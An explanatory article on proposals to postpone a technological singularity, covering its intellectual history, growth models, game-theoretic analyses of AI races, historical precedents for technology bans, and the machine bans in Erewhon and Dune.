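# Proposals to postpone a technological singularity, including restraint after a catastrophe

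## What a singularity is and what postponing it would mean

A technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence, created through technology, drives progress, so that earlier models of the future fail. People who expect one have asked for well over a century whether it could be postponed. Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who give up advanced machinery for fear that it will outgrow them, as Stephens (2015) notes in *The Technological Singularity*, and many later novelists set such a ban after a war. Engineers and policy writers have proposed treaties, limits on computing power, slower research, and even a machine designed to stop other machines. These proposals differ in what they would delay and for how long, and "singularity" has had more than one meaning.

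### Where the idea comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite. In physics, it is a place inside a black hole where the curvature of space-time becomes infinite and the known laws can't be used to predict what happens. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in 1958, when he reported a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress that kept accelerating, without superhuman minds.

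Those came with the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, its products would design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow: a chain of machines, each building a more capable successor. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine before the century was out. It would be the last invention humans need ever make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (People sometimes quote the passage without the proviso, which is a pity, since most arguments for delay begin with doubts about it.)

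Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, gave "singularity" its present sense in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. Three years later he based a novel on the idea, *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters wake after fifty million years to an Earth without people. His best-known statement of it is *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk he gave that March at a NASA-sponsored symposium. The talk quoted both Ulam and Good and disagreed with each. Vinge argued, against von Neumann's version, that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He also argued that Good's machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

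Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, because it raises human intelligence rather than building a separate machine mind. The term can easily include the biological route too. Vinge thought IA was probably easier to achieve, though he was unsure that it was safer. A ban on thinking computers would leave the other three routes open, which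 complicates any plan for delay.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) found people using the word loosely, for any ever-faster technical change with unpredictable results, and very strictly, for a moment when speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers used it for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite. Postponing a singularity in the loose sense would mean slowing technology as a whole, roughly as Butler's Erewhonians did, while postponing Good's explosion would only require breaking the chain of machines designing machines.

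Definitions also differ on how far above human the new minds would be. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives the usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", regardless of how it is built. Chalmers set a higher threshold, an intellect as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Vinge also distinguished a mind that only thinks faster than a human ("weak superhumanity") from one that thinks better. He suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed might never arrive at a human insight.

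### Why the process can seem to have an end point

Suppose the first generation of machines takes 120 days to produce its successor, and every later generation takes half as long as the one before. The waits are 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on, so after n generations 240 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) days have passed. Ten generations take all but about six hours of the 240 days, and infinitely many would fit within the 240 days. In a 1996 version that Chalmers quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky started with two years instead of 120 days, and the waits add up to four years.

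Whether there is an end point depends on the ratio of each wait to the one before. If each generation takes nine-tenths as long as the last, the end point comes at 1,200 days. If the waits shrink more gently, as 120, 60, 40, 30 and 24 days (120 divided by the number of the generation), there is no end point, because only finitely many generations arrive before any given date. Even so, a thousand of them would arrive within about 900 days. A minimum wait also removes the end point. If every new machine needs one experiment that takes at least ten days, then from day 225 on, a new generation arrives every ten days indefinitely.

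An early and more careful version came from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He did not assume the halving. He derived the speed-up from two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and starts at 1; x is the computing power that a dollar buys; and R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years, his figure for the pace at the time. A community of size 2 would double x in two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same spending buys more machine researchers, who make computing cheaper still. For any positive R, c reaches infinity in a finite time.

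Solomonoff gave three cases. With R at 1 (enough annual spending, at starting prices, to buy the equal of the whole human community), the infinity comes after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, so cutting funding alone looks like a weak way to postpone a singularity.

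He did not believe in the infinity, noting that an infinity in science usually means the equations break down near that point. He instead forecast growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. The equations hold only while the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially, which in the past required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. They also make progress proportional to the number of researchers, as if discoveries never got harder to make, and count a machine with a brain's worth of computing power as a working scientist. Chalmers added that physics limits speed and intelligence, but he thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. The infinite end point is therefore an artefact of the mathematics, but the steep growth before it may well be real.

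### Four aims that go by one name

People who want to "postpone" a singularity may want any of four things, and objections to one of them often land on another.

Some people want to forbid a singularity permanently. Such a ban works only if nobody ever breaks it. If the chance that someone breaks it is only 1 percent a year, the ban has an 82 percent chance of lasting twenty years and a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred. Vinge argues that, because of competition, a ban merely lets someone else get the technology first, which implies that the yearly chance is far higher than 1 percent.

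Others want to postpone it until a set date, or until some condition is met, for example that researchers can show how to keep Good's machine docile. In the halving series, starting ten years late moves the end point by exactly ten years and changes nothing else, so the value of the delay depends entirely on what people do with the time. A set date may arrive before anyone is ready. If the postponement instead depends on a condition that nobody ever meets, it becomes a permanent ban.

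Slowing, or pacing, is different again because development continues. If each generation takes twice as long, the series still ends, but after 480 days instead of 240. A minimum wait between generations has more effect, mostly late in the process, when the waits would otherwise be shortest. After five generations of the unslowed series, only seven and a half days remain, which is too little time for a parliament to decide anything.

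The last aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, such as human enhancement before machine minds, or methods of control before the machines that need controlling. This may not change the date of the singularity. Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, but he allowed that people could influence how it begins. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions," he wrote. He compared the situation to an avalanche that small things set off, and added that the right nudge might not be obvious.

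A singularity could also fail to arrive without anyone trying to delay it. Chalmers used the term "defeaters" for things that keep intelligent beings from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones, and he listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war, for example, could set technology back enormously, regardless of what the combatants thought about AI. The idea of a singularity might also be mistaken. Vinge took that possibility seriously and described its symptoms. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and the result would look like both a golden age and an end of progress.

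### What a delay can act on

Deliberately delaying a singularity requires controlling at least one of the inputs that drive it. The four main inputs are computing hardware, methods, researchers, and the feedback that arises when AI systems do AI research. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement once it is strong enough that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster.

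Vinge and Solomonoff both based their arguments on hardware. Chalmers, in 2010, thought the bottleneck was software, since nobody had yet found the right algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a simple account in which a model's capability is the product of training compute and the stock of "compute multipliers". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model, and compute multipliers are improvements in method that get more out of each operation. To find new multipliers, a laboratory needs researchers and computing power to test their ideas.

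Training compute and methods multiply to give capability, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. For capability to grow twice as fast while training compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. If researchers and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first.

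Cotra's formula can also be used to estimate the effect of trying to slow progress. A cap on training compute removes one source of growth, but methods keep improving. Cutting experimental computing to a quarter would halve the rate of discovery, but a fourfold increase in research labour would make up the loss. Normally no laboratory could hire that many good people, but it might not have to if machines can do the research. Solomonoff had already recognised that training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal and copying it costs very little. Once that machine exists, the supply of researchers depends largely on hardware. The formula is deliberately crude and its exact multiples are not very reliable, but it suggests why a delay that restricts one input could wear off as AI takes over more of the research.

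By late 2026 AI was doing a good part of that research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their benchmark index gave 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when it included all developers' models. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*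 (2026). Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which used Claude models for the grading, reports that Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely without people, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

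## The argument that no ban can hold, and the replies

A laboratory whose models help with its research pulls ahead of those whose models don't, so no laboratory can easily stop. Vinge centred his case against a ban on this kind of competitive pressure in one paragraph of his 1993 talk, and any plan for delay has to answer that case.

### Vinge's paragraph

In his talk *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) allowed that superhuman minds might be impossible. But if the singularity can happen, he wrote, "it will". He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage that is too attractive to give up, so progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Alluding to the commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, he argued that a law or custom against such machines restrains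 only the people who obey it, so banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

The argument applies to every advance, including the small and useful ones. Companies and governments could build a superintelligence without ever deciding to, just by repeatedly choosing not to fall behind. Each step would look much like the one before.

Vinge used the same reasoning against building safety rules into the machines. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. If the competition argument works, it defeats many safety measures as well as bans.

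Others have reached the same conclusion. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI of human level or above. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it likelier that a foreign power got there first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

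That objection is about one country stopping alone. Vinge makes a much stronger claim, that governments would continue even if all of them were afraid. A country that stops alone might lose the race, but it is harder to see why countries that all fear the outcome couldn't stop together.

Vinge still thought people could set the initial conditions, but he didn't explain why competition would allow even that, since a careful start would presumably let less careful rivals get ahead. He mostly suggested research that could earn back its cost, such as better interfaces between people and computers, so perhaps he meant small changes that wouldn't put anyone at a competitive disadvantage.

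### A game with two rivals

Suppose A and B each choose once between racing and refraining. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns A one more point whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 1 instead of 0 if B races). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a fair simplification of Vinge's argument. A signed agreement alone doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes an argument with the same structure to present-day advocates of racing and disputes it.

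The table leaves out the disaster that the governments fear. Suppose any race, whether one side runs or both do, carries a probability *p* of a disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 10.

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3 | 0 − 10*p* |
| **A races** | 4 − 10*p* | 1 − 10*p* |

If B refrains, A does better to refrain when 3 is more than 4 − 10*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.1. If B races, A does better by one point to race too, whatever the value of *p*. At *p* = 0.2, neither side gains by switching alone, whether both refrain and get 3 each or both race and get −1 each.

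The problem is now one of trust, because each side would refrain if it could count on the other to do the same. With these payoffs, A should refrain if it thinks the chance that B will refrain is more than 1/(10*p*). That threshold is one-half when *p* is 0.2 and one-fifth when *p* is 0.5. So a more dangerous race takes less trust to stop, provided that both sides know how dangerous it is.

The exact figure of 0.1 is unimportant. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) sets up a similar game with different numbers. A side loses 1 by building, a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, and everyone loses 10 in a disaster. With a 50 percent chance of disaster, each side again wants to do whatever the other does. Trust matters when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range, building is always the better choice, and above it, neither side should build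 even if the other does.

It also matters whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the table, it does not, because the technology is either deadly or safe, and if it is deadly, one developer is enough to cause the catastrophe. If each racer instead brings a separate risk, so that two racers double the danger, racing against a racer yields 1 − 20*p*, while refraining yields −10*p*. Above *p* = 0.1, it is then better to refrain whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other.

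Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers both versions and suspects that the truth is somewhere in between. To illustrate the shared risk, he imagines two neighbours who like candles and live in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other may as well light some too, since the house burns down or doesn't regardless. Conitzer finds this outcome crazy, and the best explanation he can think of is habit, since both neighbours had always lit tiny candles before the shops started selling only huge ones. Habit may also help explain the competition over Vinge's "every advance in automation". Companies learned to compete over automation when it was fairly harmless, and they may continue after the payoffs have changed.

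The same table also has a gloomier reading. When B races, the term 10*p* appears in both of A's options and cancels out, so the size of the shared disaster does not affect A's decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a more elaborate model, where the players decide when to deploy a powerful AI in a race that has already begun. Under some conditions, rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

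The result depends on the assumptions that the rival is already racing and that second place is worth almost nothing. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the table above, if the payoff for being left behind were 2 instead of 0 (before any disaster), A would have no reason to race against a rival that was racing.

Roussel and colleagues model two states, one of them ahead, that choose between racing and pausing before either is committed. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest, and if both think the harm would be small enough, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these cases, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other, as in the table. A symmetrical table can't show a further case, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because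 it sees a small chance of overtaking. The laggard resembles Vinge's "someone else", and a treaty would have to give it some reason to stop.

The benefit of winning and the harm from a disaster are also linked. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that advocates of racing expect superintelligence to overpower any rival's military. A machine that strong would also threaten the state that built it if the state lost control of it. Anyone who raises the table's 4 for winning on these grounds ought to raise its 10 for disaster as well.

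Vinge was therefore wrong to think that fear makes no difference. A government in deadly fear believes that *p* is high, so it has good reason to refrain, as long as it expects the others to refrain too. But governments may not be that afraid, or may not trust each other, and either is enough for his prediction to come true.

### How careful a race can be

Real developers can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions they take. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 −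 *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se*, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. Against that, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

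*s* = μ/(*en*)

and the teams take every precaution if μ is at least *en*. Since the winner is as careful as everyone else, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ is large, ability decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When it is close to zero, the teams take no precautions at all.

Next, let each team know its own capability but not the others'. The strong teams can afford to be careful, and the weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and the leader is just careful enough that the runner-up doesn't find it worth cutting corners to overtake. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

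| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Surprisingly, a disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

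The model assumes Vinge's conclusion, because no team in it can decline to race. Even so, two of the twelve entries are zero. Two teams that know nothing about their chances take every precaution, even though they are rivals and precautions slow them down. Vinge's claim that competition favours the more dangerous machine is therefore too general. Enmity and the number of teams are also fairly good examples of the initial conditions he thought people could set, for instance by merging projects.

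The result about knowledge seems to weaken the case for having rivals inspect each other, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of the safety research. Only racing is stable if the danger is low, and only holding back is stable if it is high. In between, either can last. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other reacts.

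The two models differ in whether rivals can react to each other. The teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, and learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. The firms in the 2026 model can respond to a breach by speeding up, but only if they can see it. Judging from two such simple models, openness probably helps rivals who have already begun to hold back and may hurt rivals who haven't.

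### People who don't want to build it

All these games assume that the players want the prize, which Chalmers didn't think was safe to assume. He reasoned that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. The claim "if it can happen, it will" leaves out the motivation. He therefore divided his "defeaters" of a singularity into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are having no wish to build, or wishing not to.

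Chalmers thought that if a singularity never happened, the most likely reason would be that people or machines did not want it. Most people might stop wanting it as it came closer, or governments might use legal, financial and military means to prevent it. The machines might also be unwilling to build their own successors, either because their designers had made them so or because they were intelligent enough to see that it was not in their interests.

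Chalmers himself raised the obvious objection that it takes only one machine of greater than human intelligence, strongly motivated to build a greater one. He replied that this is decisive only if that machine comes first, because machines that already exist may be able to control a later one. He also doubted that humans could prevent a singularity indefinitely, and he said it was far from obvious that there would be any defeaters at all. His reply therefore identifies a gap in Vinge's argument but gives little reason to expect that a singularity will be prevented.

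Grace tried to show that the gap is real by listing technologies people have held back from. From the 1970s until the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Safety or ethical worries have also slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Some useful technologies are delayed even though nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

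Her list has weaknesses. She chose the examples herself, and most show technologies that were delayed rather than prevented. The list includes nuclear weapons, which nine states have. Most of the other items would do little for a country in a war, and Vinge's argument is strongest for technologies that would help a country win one.

But a ban that only slows the technology still helps if the aim is to postpone it. Grace complains that people treat any delay that can't last forever as if it were no delay at all, and Vinge does this in his paragraph. He says that someone else will get the technology first, but not how much later that would be than without a ban. If the other developer is ten years behind, the ban delays the technology by ten years.

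Grace also points out that countries with very different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions, sometimes without any agreement. If a technology really is bad for whoever builds it, each country can work that out separately, which she compares to people everywhere avoiding eating sand.

### Three precedents

Scientists' favorite example is the Asilomar meeting. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about accidentally creating new diseases. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 that asked for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150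 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under safety rules.

Those rules are still in force in the United States, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in issuing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

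The pause worked, but it lasted only seven months and required little of anyone. It had a clear condition for ending, and the people it restrained mostly knew one another. They also had a selfish reason to be careful. *Trust in Science* notes that Berg later recalled a fear that public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can postpone work until they have met a condition, but it provides very little evidence about whether a ban could hold for decades against people who stood to gain by breaking it.

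Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much better as a precedent. Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Less than a year later, the Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature, and many countries passed laws against it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Even so, there has been no verified birth of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious sect announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

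Grace groups cloning with the genetic modification of humans, as technologies that countries barely pursue even though both would make them more competitive. It seems doubtful that cloning would, and hardly anyone had a strong temptation to resist. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and a cloned child would take some twenty years to be of use to any government.

The genetic modification of humans is stronger evidence against Vinge's argument, because someone did go first and other countries didn't rush to catch up. A researcher in China edited the genes of embryos that became babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

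The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest of the three cases, because it restrained states and the technology was a weapon. It came into effect on 26 March 1975, only a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union, one of the three states that held the treaty's official texts, was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

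This is very close to what Vinge predicted. Most countries kept the ban, and the one that cheated got far ahead. But the rest of his argument fits less well. The United States gave up its own offensive programme in 1969 and did not restart it, even after learning of the Soviet one. The Soviet Union also gained little that anyone can point to, probably because nuclear weapons already deterred both sides. In the terms of the table, being left behind in germ weapons was not a disaster. Being left behind in AI might be far worse, in which case countries would be more tempted to cheat, and to follow any country that did.

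The convention also made cheating easy, because it has no inspectors. Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was mainly from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the ban took effect.

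## Machines forbidden by law and faith: Erewhon and Dune

The longest-lasting bans on machines are fictional. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country has lived without advanced machinery for four or five centuries. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) and its sequels, nearly all of humanity has done without computers for more than ten thousand years. Both writers worked out what their bans covered, how people kept them in force and what those people gave up, though a novel can't show that a ban would hold.

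### A call for war on the machines

Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin and began to wonder whether machines evolve too. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, the *Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". The letter, which appears in *Canterbury Pieces*, describes machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. People take the place of natural selection by keeping the useful machines and discarding the rest. Butler thought machines were improving far faster than any animal, and he concluded that humans were creating their own successors.

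He expected the succession to be comfortable for humans. They would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines would look after people because they would need people to feed and repair them. Even so, he called for immediate "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone said this was impossible, it would prove that human servitude had already begun.

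Butler's argument treats any practical objection to the plan as evidence for it. But it also makes the plan useless, because by his own test it was already too late in 1863.

### The Book of the Machines

Butler wrote a more careful version for his novel. The narrator of *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range and finds a country where the authorities confiscate his watch and keep old machines in a museum. He learns that a professor's book led to this, and he translates parts of it in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines".

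The professor first argues that machines may become more conscious, even though they have little consciousness now. Nobody who saw the earth when it was a hot, cooling ball would have expected minds to appear on it, yet they did.

The professor in *Erewhon* next argues from the speed at which machines develop. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and notes that machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand, which is one part in twenty thousand of that time. The world, he adds, may last another twenty million years. He fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, though he says he fears none of the existing ones. He wants people to destroy the most advanced machines even though he admits that they are harmless.

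The professor rejects the objection that machines can't breed. He argues that they reproduce with human help, just as red clover reproduces with the help of the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Machines already make the parts of other machines, he adds, and each kind of part has its own "breeders". His argument is a distant precursor of I. J. Good's chain of machines that design better machines, although in Butler's version people still do the designing.

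The professor's best argument is that people come to depend on machines gradually. Each new machine makes its owner better off, so nobody notices a point at which to object, and "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". An owner who fails to replace old machines with better ones falls behind competitors who do. Machines can't struggle with one another as animals do, but people do the struggling for them. The professor concludes that everyone must stop together, and soon. Vinge made much the same point about competition 121 years later but concluded that nobody could stop.

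The professor urges haste because the longer people wait, the more of them there will be who can't live without the machines. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, and suddenly losing it would be like doubling the population overnight with no extra food. If humanity lost every tool, even knives and clothing, and all knowledge of how to make more, he reckons it would die out in six weeks. Since people can't destroy all machines, he says they should destroy as many as they can spare, which departs from the letter of 1863.

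The professor seems right that stopping later would take more sacrifice, but waiting also gives people time to learn whether the danger is real. Suppose that stopping in fifty years would take twice the sacrifice of stopping now. If there is a better than even chance that the danger will turn out by then to be imaginary, waiting takes less sacrifice on average, provided that stopping is still possible. The professor never considers this. He mentions opponents who think that machine rule would be kind and is at least ten thousand years away, but his only answer is that he shrinks with horror from the thought of anything surpassing his race.

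The professor is a character, and Butler didn't necessarily share his views, though people who cite Butler as an early prohibitionist attribute them to him. The narrator speaks of the professor's "reasoning, or unreasoning", and later remarks that the Erewhonians cut their own throats in the matter of machinery. In the novel's prefaces, Butler denied that he was mocking Darwin and hinted that his target was another book's misuse of analogy.

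### The reply that machines are limbs

Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to answer the professor. Butler had already tried out the answer in 1865 in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), a second piece for the *Press*. In it he corrected the mistake of "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself.

On this view a machine is an extra limb. A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Other animals' limbs are all attached to their bodies, but man is a "machinate mammal" with limbs scattered around the world. Humans therefore evolve through their machines, and destroying the machines would be a kind of amputation.

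This is an early case for intelligence amplification, and it includes some of the worries about it. In "Lucubratio Ebria" Butler wrote that the rich can afford many more limbs than the poor, which makes rich and poor differ more than any two races do. The Erewhonian author classifies people by horse-power, and the narrator's wealthy host has at least 500,000. The author also fears that machines will protect the weak from competition until the human body withers and leaves only "soul and mechanism".

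The reply works against the claim that machines are a rival species, but it is weaker against the claim about dependence, since a person can't easily give up a limb either. It also assumes that the owner's mind directs the limb, which is true of a spade but would be doubtful for a machine that made decisions. The Erewhonians thought the professor had the better argument.

### The washerwoman's mangle, and the war that followed

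In Butler's *Erewhon*, the professor asked his country to destroy all the improvements of the previous three hundred years. He would have preferred five hundred, but he accepted the need for compromise. The parties then argued for several years over a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled that the mangle was dangerous and settled on a limit of 271 years, which was just long enough to ban it. They also forbade all further invention. The law treats an inventor like someone with typhus, and Erewhon punishes illness as a crime.

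If Britain had adopted the same limit in 1872, it would have kept whatever was in use by 1601, including printing presses, clocks and cannon, but not the steam engine. The rule ignores how dangerous a machine is. That makes it absurd but also practical, because a court can determine a device's age much more easily than whether the device might one day have descendants that think.

Readers often assume that a war taught the Erewhonians to give up their machines. Butler put the events in a different order, though he scattered them over several chapters:

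1. The professor's book wins over the country, and the parties argue about the limit.
2. The Erewhonians destroy the newer machines and fall into deep misery.
3. A reaction against the change nearly succeeds. Civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" lasts for many years and is said to halve the population.
4. The anti-machinists win and wipe out all opposition.
5. About two hundred years before the narrator arrives, passions have cooled so far that scholars begin to collect and study the old machines.

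The catastrophe in *Erewhon* is a result of the ban, not the reason for it. The closing passage on the machines puts the "reactionary civil wars" after the destruction, and another passage describes the war as part of a reaction to the change. The chapter containing that second passage also has the victors wrecking the complicated machines and burning the engineers' workshops, as if the destruction came after the war. The dates don't agree either, since the revolution happened about four hundred years ago in one chapter and five hundred in another. Butler admitted that the book had inconsistencies and attributed them to the Erewhonians.

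Although the anti-machinists were fighting to end invention, they used every known improvement in weapons during the war and invented several new ones, because they couldn't safely stop while they had rivals. The ban was safe only after the war, when the victors had killed their rivals at home and the mountains kept out everyone else.

The Erewhonians still know how the machines worked. Their scholars have written countless treatises on the fragments in the museums, but only a lunatic would think of using them. People break the law so rarely that the authorities can safely forgive a foreigner with a watch. In Chalmers's terms, the ban now depends on a lack of motivation, so it doesn't restrain people like the narrator, who doesn't share the Erewhonians' aversion to machines. He publishes his story to raise money so that he can profit from his discovery, and he hides the country's location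 because he fears richer men will get there first.

### The Butlerian Jihad

Herbert placed his ban in the distant past of a human empire spread over thousands of worlds. The Butlerian Jihad, whose name many readers take as a tribute to Samuel Butler, was a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It lasted 93 years and ended about a century before the empire's calendar begins. *Dune* opens more than ten thousand years later, and people still obey its chief commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

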